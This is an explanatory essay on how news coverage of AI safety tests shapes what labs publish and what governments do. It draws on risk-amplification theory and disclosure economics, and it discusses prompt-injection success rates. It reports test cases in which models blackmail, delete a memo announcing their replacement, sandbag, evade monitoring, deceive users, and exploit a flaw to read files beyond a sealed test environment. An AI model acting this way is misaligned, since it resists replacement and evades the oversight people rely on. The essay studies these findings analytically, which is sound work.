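# How news coverage of AI safety tests affects what labs publish and what governments do

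## From a safety test to a headline

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, usually before release, and publish part of what they find. Most of the results interest only specialists, but a few become news stories, and some of those stories reach lawmakers. Much of this testing is called red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI system do something harmful or unwanted in order to find its weaknesses. One red-teamer might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Another might hide an instruction in a web page and see whether an AI assistant that reads the page follows it.

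*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games through computer security to AI. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. Security red teams agree formal rules of engagement and follow a settled procedure for disclosing what they find, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, judged AI red-teaming weak on both counts. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that testing cannot guarantee that a model is safe, so companies also use it to manage how the public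 and regulators see the risk.

### Who tests, and where the results appear

Labs run most safety tests themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026). It also brought in outsiders, including the security firm Gray Swan, which supplied a set of attacks it had developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the two governments' testing bodies. Other evaluators work more independently. METR, a research group that measures how well models work on their own, lists evaluations done in partnership with labs and reviews of the labs' own risk assessments in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Independent and academic researchers test whatever models they can access.

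The main document is the system card, which a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together, on a separate schedule. Academic results come out as papers, though much of the work on deceptive behaviour first appears in blog posts and social media threads, without peer review. Labs publish incident disclosures when a test has gone wrong.

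### Three kinds of finding

News reports often run together three kinds of result that support quite different conclusions. The examples here are fictional.

Testers build a copy of a hospital's booking system and tell a model to break into it. The model succeeds in six of ten tries. The testers have found a capability, meaning something the model can do.

Another team has a model work as the mail assistant at a fictional shipping firm, where it comes across a memo announcing its replacement. Nobody tells the model to interfere, but it deletes the memo in 12 of 100 runs. This is a finding about the model's tendency, which researchers call "propensity". It comes from a constructed scenario, a fictional situation that testers build to see how a model behaves under particular pressures.

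A third team sets up a practice network and forgets to disconnect it from the internet. The model logs in to a real company's server and copies customer records. This is a test incident, an event in which a model under test affects real systems or people outside the test.

A model's capability to do something is distinct from its tendency, or propensity, to do it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, point out that a model might take steps to avoid shutdown without being able to prevent it, or be able to prevent it but never try unless told to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the distinction explicit by adopting a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". People worried about criminals using a model need to know its capabilities,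 because the criminals will direct it to use them. If the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own, they also need to know its propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore calls for tests of dangerous capabilities and, to estimate the likelihood of harm, of propensities to use them. Methods for measuring propensity are less mature. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a formal method and shows that models with similar capabilities can perform differently because of traits such as risk aversion.

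Researchers disagree about how much constructed scenarios reveal. Summerfield's team object that many studies rely on elaborate fictional scenarios that appear designed to encourage unethical behaviour. Their examples include Anthropic's 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. The scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The team make a similar point about "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on a test. In one much-cited study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to hazardous questions, and the models did, which is consistent with their simply following instructions.

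Constructed scenarios can still anticipate real behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched 183,420 conversation records that users had posted on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a deployed AI system appeared to deceive its user, ignore a direct instruction or do something comparable. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but some involved behaviours previously seen only in experiments. The percentage reported from a constructed scenario still doesn't show how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

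A test incident needs no such extrapolation because it actually happened, but incidents vary widely in severity and may reflect the testers' mistakes as much as the model's tendencies. Anthropic's September card describes an incident the company rates as low severity, in which an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment and read files beyond it. In the same card, Anthropic raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the more serious test incidents of 2026.

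Coverage of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, shows how easily a finding about what a model can do becomes a claim about what it tends to do. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* goes on to describe "a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight", which most readers would take as a habit. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that researchers had deliberately instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it could sometimes do so while carrying out simulated sabotage. In OpenAI's broader tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The capability is still serious because a monitor is weak if a model can evade it when told to.

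### What a percentage measures

Red-team results usually reach the public as a success rate, such as an attack working 18% of the time. That rate depends on the whole test, not only on the model.

The instructions given to testers are another part of a safety test. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a paper from November, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Some gave the tester little more than an order to make the AI behave badly, while others ran past five hundred words. The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK institute and the Korean university KAIST, and rewrote each for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version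 and aimed them at five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. The researchers kept the attacker and the method of attack the same throughout.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). Short and long instructions both worked better than medium ones. Wording mattered more for the strongest target, GLM-5.2. A lab could truthfully report that attacks on it succeeded 13.9% of the time, using instructions that simply named "physical harm", or 5.3% of the time, using instructions that specified making the poison ricin. The second rate was apparently lower because the explicit request triggered refusals.

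The findings on examples, definitions and length are weaker than those on the level of detail because the team did not vary these features independently. Examples and definitions were fixed in the original five texts, so some other quality of those texts might explain the difference. The attackers were also AI systems, and people may respond differently to the same wording. But the patterns held when the team repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target. The team's practical conclusion that nobody can interpret a success rate without the instructions used to produce it seems right.

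The number of attempts matters even more. Anthropic's September card reports several tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in material an AI assistant will read. All the figures below are for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection of 1,804 known attacks | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | 0.1% |
| Fixed collection of 1,804 known attacks | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% |
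| Attacker trained on the 40 test scenarios, coding tasks | Share of all attempts that succeed | 9.26% |
| The same attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | Scenarios with at least one success | 31 of 40 |
| The same attacker, with injection detectors switched on | Scenarios with at least one success | 18 of 40 |

"Attackers succeed one time in a thousand" and "attackers broke more than three-quarters of the scenarios" are both accurate descriptions of this model. The second comes from a test that Anthropic deliberately made generous to the attacker by allowing 200 tries, which an attacker would rarely get at a real target.

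A reader also cannot convert the success rate for a single attempt into the rate for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that a single attack on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. The formula would give about 98% after 20 attempts, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

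Test results also depend on how testers treat odd behaviour. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) cautioned that its estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and handled cheating. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about a model's capability, without an account of the tools and prompting behind it, is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

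A failure rate, even a fully documented one, is not the probability that a user will come to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 standard safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, which don't measure how bad a failure would be. Harm in actual use also depends on how often people make the dangerous request. When the team combined failure rates with estimates of that frequency, models with similar scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

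### The route to a headline

Several people handle a test result before it reaches the news, and any of them can leave out a condition that qualifies it. Testers choose which runs to write up, and the lab's editors may then review the draft. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it appeared. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. A company may therefore have reviewed even an outside evaluator's report on its product, though the arrangement with METR does not prove that OpenAI softened anything.

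The published report is long. Anthropic's September card runs past 200 pages, with a summary of about four. OpenAI issued a short public overview of Astra's results that refers readers to the full card. Writers of specialist newsletters and blogs read the whole document and pick out what has changed since the last model. General reporters, with a launch-day deadline, probably rely on the summaries and the specialists. Social media users share a screenshot or a single striking sentence, and advocates and legislators may see the result in that form.

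According to the 2023 GPT-4 system card, the model tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, and posed as a blind person to do so. The story later appeared in a New York Times article on how AI could destroy humanity. Summerfield and colleagues note that accounts of the test usually left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and that a researcher did the browsing because the model could not. They fault academics as well as journalists for the omission.

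Influence also runs the other way, because legislators' worries can decide what gets tested next. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that a group of US senators had written to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask how he would use the government's testing centre to identify risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Three effects and a problem of cause

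Publicity might alter how far the public trusts AI and the companies that make it. It might also make labs more or less willing to publish unfavourable results. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models the hopeful case, in which the threat to a developer's reputation partly substitutes for regulation. Publicity might also lead regulators to give more attention to risks that make good stories and less to duller ones.

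It is difficult to show that coverage caused any of these, because the worst results attract the most coverage and would also justify action without it. In the invented case of the copied customer records, newspapers would report the incident, but a regulator would very likely open an inquiry even if they did not, perhaps after a call from the company concerned. An inquiry that begins a week after a front-page story is therefore weak evidence that the coverage caused it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a computer simulation of the whole system, builds in the same link between severity and coverage. Critical incidents always receive a headline, while lesser events compete for six places a round. Researchers can rerun a simulation with the news outlet removed, but they cannot rerun a parliament's decisions without the press.

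Public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on news reports, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, so their incident counts partly reflect the amount of coverage. The researchers tried to get around this by comparing two trends on X. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the study period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold. This suggests that growing attention doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents, although users may also have learned from publicity what to look for and post.

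Legal duties also make it harder to tell why labs publish what they do. Anthropic's current procedures follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a fuller system card after a bad headline may be due more to a legal duty than to the headline. The most useful evidence comes from cases where coverage doesn't match severity, such as a mild result that made the front page or a serious one that nobody reported, and from experiments that randomly assign readers different accounts of the same test.

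## The theory of how societies amplify or play down risks

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out to explain why some risks get far more or far less attention than experts think they deserve. In the 1980s, an accident that killed nobody could cripple an industry, while few people worried about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. The paper's explanation became known as the Social Amplification of Risk Framework (SARF). Risk amplification is the process by which institutions, media and individuals make the public response to a risk larger than technical assessments would suggest. Risk attenuation is the opposite process, in which a risk that experts rate as serious draws little response.

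The Nevada Nuclear Waste Project Office helped to fund the 1988 paper. According to *After amplification* (2003), a critique, a dispute over a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, had prompted questions about amplification. Researchers still use the framework. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, 2025) uses it to study twenty years of US risk news, and some researchers have begun to apply it to AI.

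A technical risk assessment usually multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. By that measure, one certain death equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths, but most people don't see them as equal. They also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe. Kasperson's team thought some of these concerns were legitimate and that the technical definition was too narrow to guide policy by itself.

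### From an event to a public response

The team's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that nobody was likely to die from the radioactivity it released, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much.

SARF begins with a risk event, which makes a risk visible and sets off signals about it. Examples include accidents, discoveries of pollution and reports that people have been exposed to a hazard. A signal is any message about the risk, and it can carry several layers of meaning. During the Three Mile Island accident, news spread that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days and blow the top off. This message contained a fact (the bubble), an inference (the explosion) and, for many people, a symbol, because anything nuclear called up a mushroom cloud. Kasperson's team suspected that adding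 or removing such symbols was the most powerful way to change a message.

Signals then pass through stations, which are people or organisations that receive, interpret and pass on information about a risk. They include the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, newspapers, campaign groups and neighbours. A station can change a signal when interpreting it and again when rewording it for others. It passes on only a fraction of what it receives, draws conclusions using rules of thumb, and judges what the information means for its own values and social circle. People who receive the signal later react to the station's version.

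The 1988 paper lists four features of information that can strengthen the response to a risk: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolizes. Volume can matter even when the reporting is accurate. The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that the amount of coverage of Three Mile Island helped define the issue. Balanced coverage may do little to weaken the response, since it is unclear whether reassuring claims can cancel out frightening ones.

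Later experiments support the idea that messages change as they travel. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, a review of the research since 2003, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) cite, for example, a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which risk messages were passed along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter, less accurate and less alike. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues also ask whether "social" is still the right word when a platform's ranking software determines which posts people see.

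### Why a small accident can alarm people

Paul Slovic, a psychologist and co-author of the 1988 paper, had argued a year earlier in the journal *Science* that an event matters partly as a signal of what may follow. A train crash that kills many people may disturb few beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains and know roughly how often they crash. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much wider concern if people take it to mean that the experts do not understand or cannot control the technology, and that worse accidents are therefore likely.

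Slovic's surveys asked people to rate hazards on a long list of qualities, and the ratings fell into two main clusters. One was dread, which included lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. The other was unfamiliarity. People worried about hazards that were new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. But a disaster doesn't necessarily raise every rating. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared small surveys taken just before and after the 1986 accident. Dread rose, but respondents also thought the risks were better known and less severe.

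Kasperson's team listed events with high signal value and the message people might take from each. AI testing has fairly close counterparts to all of these events.

| Event in the 1988 list | What people may conclude | Counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| A report that industrial gases are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared | A system card reports a dangerous capability that no earlier model had |
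| Officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks | A lab's safety researcher resigns in protest |
| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous site | The managers are not in control | A model under test enters a real company's server |
| Scientists dispute whether a study is valid | The experts do not understand the hazard | Researchers dispute whether a blackmail test was realistic |
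| Regulators describe contamination as a very low risk compared with others | The managers do not care who gets hurt | A lab describes the risk of catastrophe as "low" |

The last row is a problem for labs, because a statement meant to reassure people can add to their alarm.

### Ripple effects

A ripple effect is a consequence that spreads beyond those first affected. The accident at Three Mile Island devastated the company that ran the plant. The whole nuclear industry then faced stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition. Kasperson's team thought the accident might even have raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. But American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, so the accident can't account for all of the nuclear industry's decline.

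Some ripples change the physical danger. After the accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, which added risk because shutting down and starting up are the riskiest stages of running a plant.

Competitors can suffer as well. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

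### A red-team result in the same terms

Much of this also applies to AI. In the example of the invented mail assistant that deleted a memo about its own replacement in 12 of 100 runs, the finding is the event, and the figure is the factual part of the signal. "The model resists being replaced" is an inference from that figure, and a newspaper that prints a picture of a killer robot from a film beside the story adds a symbol. The stations are everyone who handles the result between the testers and the legislators, and any of them may leave out that the shipping firm was fictional.

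Nobody lost a real memo in the test, so people outside the lab would care about the result only for its signal value, meaning what it suggests about later models in real offices. AI also has the qualities that raised concern in Slovic's surveys. It is new, its makers can't fully explain how it works, and most people have no say in how companies build it. Possible ripple effects include new testing rules, lost customers and suspicion of other labs' models.

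The framework fits less closely at the start of the sequence. Kasperson's team defined risk events as manifestations of a risk. A test incident meets that definition because a model actually did something to somebody's system. A constructed scenario produces something closer to a forecast of harm, usually without a victim. It still falls within the framework, because the ozone report in the 1988 list was also a scientific finding about harm mostly still to come. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, a theoretical review, recounts how worrying but unpublished research findings set off heavy coverage of the risks of genetically modified food in Britain in 1999.

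The lack of an agreed level of risk is a bigger problem. At Three Mile Island, specialists could estimate the radiation released and the deaths it was likely to cause, then compare the public reaction with that estimate. For the mail assistant, they would need to know how often real models will encounter such a memo, what the models will do and how much damage will follow, and experts disagree about all three. A reader who shares the doubts of Summerfield's team about constructed scenarios might think a front-page story amplifies the risk, while one who expects the behaviour to spread might think the same story is proportionate or late.

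Researchers can compare a story with the test report and note which test conditions the story omits. This measures the story's accuracy but gives little indication of whether the reaction to it was proportionate, because a garbled story may still lead to a sensible inquiry. Researchers can also ask a panel of experts to rate several results before any coverage appears and use the ratings as a baseline, though another panel might rate the results differently.

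The source of the signal also differs, because red-teamers decide what to provoke, while radiation monitors at a damaged plant record something that has already happened. Even in older industries, the choice of what to measure could affect which risks people heard about. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Amid public worry about contaminated food and groundwater, the agency focused on those two routes, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. The public heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from air. An AI testing institute that plans its tests around recent news coverage could make the same mistake.

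### Attenuation

The 1988 paper's examples of attenuated risks are indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxins, potent carcinogens that can occur in peanut butter. People need some attenuation, since nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard, but it becomes dangerous when it delays protection that would have worked.

The opioid crisis is the most developed case in the later literature. Cantor and colleagues, in a study described in the 2022 review, found that the public response in the United States stayed muted before 2011 even as signals of the risk grew stronger. That delay let the problem grow into a national emergency. Afterwards, media attention rose and people began looking for someone to hold accountable. *Reporting on the opioid crisis (2000–2018)*, a study of coverage in *The Globe and Mail*, describes a similar delay in Canada. Academic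 evidence of harm had appeared by the late 1990s and early 2000s, but neither experts nor the press warned consistently about misuse and dependence until 2009.

Early research had promoted opioids for pain and played down the danger of addiction. The Canadian study suggests that this first impression became an anchor that was hard to shift with later evidence. If so, scientists and doctors played down the risk before the press did. Cantor's team add that SARF gives too little weight to economic incentives, which did much to keep the risk quiet.

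Something similar could happen to the results of a safety test. Suppose testers find that a model which helps clerks assess disability claims wrongly rejects one valid claim in fifty. The finding involves no villain or frightening symbol, and it fills half a page of a 200-page system card, beside a section on nerve agents. The lab has customers for the product and little reason to draw attention to the fault. Reporters and newsletter writers pass over it. The harm could still be large if agencies use the model on millions of claims.

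Researchers also find attenuation harder to study, because they can count headlines about blackmail but have no obvious way to count stories that nobody wrote. Most of the studies in the 2022 review concern amplification, even though the review describes attenuation as just as common. Research on AI coverage could have the same bias if it starts from famous stories and works backwards. Researchers could avoid much of this bias by starting from the system cards and following every serious result, whether or not it made the news.

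### Criticisms and replies

Rayner's *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity* (1988) criticized the social amplification of risk framework (SARF) in the same journal issue as the original paper. According to the 2022 review, Rayner argued that SARF favors a "correct" expert assessment and treats everything after it as distortion. Also in 1988, the sociologist Arie Rip asked how anyone could tell whether a particular risk had been amplified.

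Kasperson and colleagues had tried to preempt this objection. They denied that there is a true risk and a distorted one, and counted the social response as part of the risk itself. They even called amplification a corrective, since ordinary risk analysis leaves out harms such as lost confidence in institutions. But they opened their paper by asking why risks that experts consider minor provoke such strong reactions, and that question makes sense only if the experts' estimates are a reliable measure of risk. Kasperson started from the same comparison 24 years later in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012).

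Busby and Duckett, whose work the 2022 review discusses, propose that researchers stop ranking the expert view above the rest and study how different groups form their responses and react to each other's. Rayner's objection is then much weaker, but "amplified" can then mean only "larger than some particular group thinks justified". That seems the right use of the word for AI tests, provided the writer names the group.

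*It was like the Titanic*, a 2019 essay on the blog of the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research institute, argues that SARF has no scale for judging whether a risk has drawn too much attention. Counting Twitter mentions of the Zika virus, for example, can't provide one. The essay also finds that "amplification" sometimes means that a risk gets more attention and sometimes that it does more damage. Attenuation can also increase damage, so in the second sense the two terms are not opposites. The danger at Grenfell Tower in London went largely unnoticed before the fire, but that did not make the building less risky. Using both terms only for the size of the response, and discussing harm separately, clears up this part of the confusion.

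The essay's political warning may matter more in practice. Calling a risk amplified discredits the people who worry about it, while calling it neglected is a way of asking for action. A company and a campaign group could describe the same test result in these two ways even if they agreed on the facts.

Critics also say that SARF portrays the public as too passive. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), by Petts, Horlick-Jones and Murdock for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, combined an analysis of newspaper and television reporting of risk in the first half of 1999 with research on how people interpret such issues. It found that people weighed what experts or journalists told them against personal experience and local knowledge, and that the media responded to their audiences' concerns. The researchers considered the framework useful for raising questions but unable to explain the media's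 influence fully.

The 1988 paper does include friends and co-workers among the stations, and it treats everyone who receives a signal as a station too. A study of vaccination decisions cited in the 2022 review found that stories shared among friends influenced behaviour more than any other channel. Even so, the framework's picture of a signal travelling outward from an expert encourages researchers to study newspapers and assume how readers respond. The 2022 review acknowledges that researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than into showing how it changes people's minds.

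Another complaint is that SARF describes more than it predicts. The 1988 paper presented it as "a fledgling conceptual framework" and left its predictive power to "the test of time". The 2022 review still says that it is not a predictive theory, but defends it as a way to organise evidence and find hypotheses. Cantor's team came to a similar conclusion in their work on opioids. SARF helped them to organise the history, but they could not use it to judge whether society's response had been appropriate.

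A framework that can label any outcome afterwards explains little, but some of SARF's claims can be tested, and one test involved a situation close to that of an AI lab. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) used surveys from before, during and after the 1999 British coverage of genetically modified food. Perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell when it subsided, as SARF would suggest. Perceived benefit fell and stayed down, apparently permanently, although the follow-up lasted only about a year. Trust in the regulators did not change, which counts against the common assumption that every scare erodes it.

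### What SARF predicts about safety tests

The clearest prediction about trust is that damage will spread. A publicised result from one lab should lower confidence in its rivals, as one country's contaminated cheese hurt producers in another. The damage may also spread to other technologies. In British workshops run by Cox and colleagues, participants distrusted assurances about removing carbon dioxide from the air because, they said, experts had told them that fracking was safe. The genetically modified food study suggests that trust in regulators may not fall, so surveys need to measure trust in the lab, its competitors and the government separately. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, likewise doubt that public trust is collapsing in general.

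News coverage of disagreement should also make a risk seem greater. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave readers invented news stories about public meetings. Readers rated the risk higher when the stories were full of distrust and controversy than when they were calm, although the information about the risk was the same. If the effect carries over to AI, a report that researchers are arguing over a blackmail test would worry readers more than the result alone, even when the critics in the story think the result is exaggerated. An inexpensive experiment could test this.

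The predictions about publication are less definite. A lab is a station that can anticipate ripple effects, so heavy coverage of one result should change what it tests and how it words the next system card. The ripple effects should also lead labs that the story never mentioned to adjust. SARF does not predict whether labs will test and publish more or less. The 1988 list of secondary effects includes closer monitoring of risks, which favours fuller reports, and higher liability costs, which could produce a chilling effect, where labs test or publish less for fear of the consequences. A change in either direction would fit the framework, so only an absence of change after a major story would count against it.

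If SARF is right, governments will respond more to an event's signal value than to its measured harm. They will act faster on a test incident that injured no one but involved a new kind of model than on a larger but familiar harm such as ordinary online fraud. New rules will also concentrate on whatever route to harm the news has made vivid, as the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment did, and leave less vivid findings for later. Theorists of "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a danger seem more likely, expect much the same. To test the idea, researchers could have experts rate the severity of many published results without knowing which ones became news, then see which results governments acted on. SARF is wrong about policy if severity alone explains the pattern, but it would gain support if coverage still predicts action among results that the experts rated equally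 severe.

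## What a lab gains or loses by publishing an alarming result

A lab that finds something alarming in its own model has to decide how much to publish beyond what the law requires. The social amplification framework doesn't predict whether expecting heavy coverage would make the lab publish more or less. Economists have studied the same choice for decades in companies deciding what to tell customers and shareholders, and their models do predict which would happen once it is known how much publicity would hurt the company.

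### Why silence should count as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a seller often gains nothing by keeping quiet, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose ten labs run the same test of how well a model resists attack and get the scores 1 to 10, with 10 the best. Each can publish its score or keep it secret, but can't lie. If all ten keep quiet, customers assume that each has the average score, 5.5, so every lab with a 6 or more does better by publishing. Customers can then work out that the silent labs scored between 1 and 5 and assume a 3 for each, so the labs with a 4 and a 5 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 2, so the lab with a 3 publishes, and then to 1.5, so the lab with a 2 publishes. Only the lab with a 1 stays silent,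 and customers can work out its score.

If customers assume that a lab hiding its score has a bad one, the labs with better scores will publish to set themselves apart, until nearly every lab has published. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if publishing costs nothing, customers know that every lab has a score, and they notice which labs have kept quiet. AI customers may well not notice, since few readers of a long system card could name the tests missing from it.

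Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of publishing, such as giving useful information to competitors. A company then publishes only news good enough to outweigh that cost. Investors can't tell whether a silent company has terrible news or just news that wasn't worth the cost, so they judge its silence less harshly.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered investors who don't know whether a company has any news. If a company with bad news stays silent, they may assume it has none. The effect is large even when publishing is free. Suppose test scores are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and customers think there is a 50% chance that a lab has run the test. The lab does best by withholding the worst 41% of results. Customers then estimate a silent lab's score at 0.41, so a lab that scored lower looks better if it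 doesn't publish. Even if customers are 90% sure the lab has run the test, it does best by withholding the worst 24%.

### A worked example

A simple model like Verrecchia's shows how publicity affects a lab's decision whether to publish. Each result has a reassurance value *v*, which is what the lab would gain if everyone read the result and drew the right conclusion. *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0, for the most alarming result, to 1, for the most reassuring.

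News coverage adds a further loss, which the example sets at *k*(1 − *v*) because reassuring results seldom make headlines. This loss is zero for the best result and *k* for the worst. The publicity loss, *k*, is therefore what a lab expects to lose from coverage of the worst result, through damage to its reputation, lost customers or legal exposure. If *v* roughly reflects how a well-informed reader would react, *k* reflects the extra reaction from risk amplification.

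Publishing is therefore worth *v* − *k*(1 − *v*) to the lab. If the lab keeps quiet, customers know it has a result but not what it is, so they assume the average of the results a lab would withhold. The lab also faces an expected penalty for concealment, *d*, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Silence is therefore worth that average minus *d*.

Publishing becomes more attractive as results improve, so the lab publishes everything above some cut-off *t* and withholds everything below it. The withheld results run evenly from 0 to *t* and average *t*/2. At the cut-off itself, publishing and silence pay the same:

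*t* − *k*(1 − *t*) = *t*/2 − *d*

Collecting the terms in *t* gives *t*(*k* + 1/2) = *k* − *d*, and so

*t* = (*k* − *d*)/(*k* + 1/2)

Because all results are equally likely, *t* is also the share of results the lab withholds. If *k* is no larger than *d*, the lab publishes everything.

With a modest publicity cost (*k* = 0.25) and no penalty for concealment, the lab withholds the worst third of its results. If *k* rises to 1, it withholds the worst two-thirds, including some that are better than average. For example, a lab with a result of 0.6 would get 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by publishing it, while withholding it would yield one-third. With *k* still at 1, a concealment penalty of 0.25 reduces the withheld share to half.

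Customers in this example correctly assume that a silent lab has a poor result, so on average they aren't fooled. But they can't tell whether a silent lab's result is 0.6 or 0.1, and neither can a regulator deciding which lab to inspect.

A real lab can also publish a result but soften it, which the model above doesn't account for. Anthropic published success rates for both single and repeated attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, but it could truthfully have given only the single-attack rate, which was much lower.

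### Does alarm hurt a lab or help it?

So far the example has assumed that coverage hurts the lab. Many critics of the AI companies think it helps, which would make *k* negative. Publishing any result would then be worth at least *v* to the lab, while staying silent would be worth no more than the average of the withheld results. The best withheld result would always be worth more if published, so the lab would publish it, then the next best, and so on until it had published everything, by the same reasoning as with the ten labs.

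If *k* is between 0 and −1, the lab still prefers a reassuring result, but the attention offsets part of the damage from an alarming one. If *k* is below −1, the lab gains more from a frightening result than from a reassuring one, so it has a reason to look for frightening results and exaggerate them. People who call AI alarm "marketing" could be making either claim, and the second needs much stronger evidence.

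The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for regulation and independent testing, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

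Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI's danger advertise its power. AI companies have spent enormous sums on an unproven business, and they can justify the spending only if the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Buyers who believe that AI could end civilisation will easily believe that it can handle routine tasks such as answering email. Serazio also notes that prominent figures signed an open letter asking for a pause in March 2023, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. He accepts that the risks may be real, but says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

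Other critics use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not question the sincerity of Coxon and Hubinger, but he doubts that language models have goals of their own in the sense the warnings require. He says the danger also serves as a reason to keep building, on the grounds that conscientious people must get there before reckless ones do.

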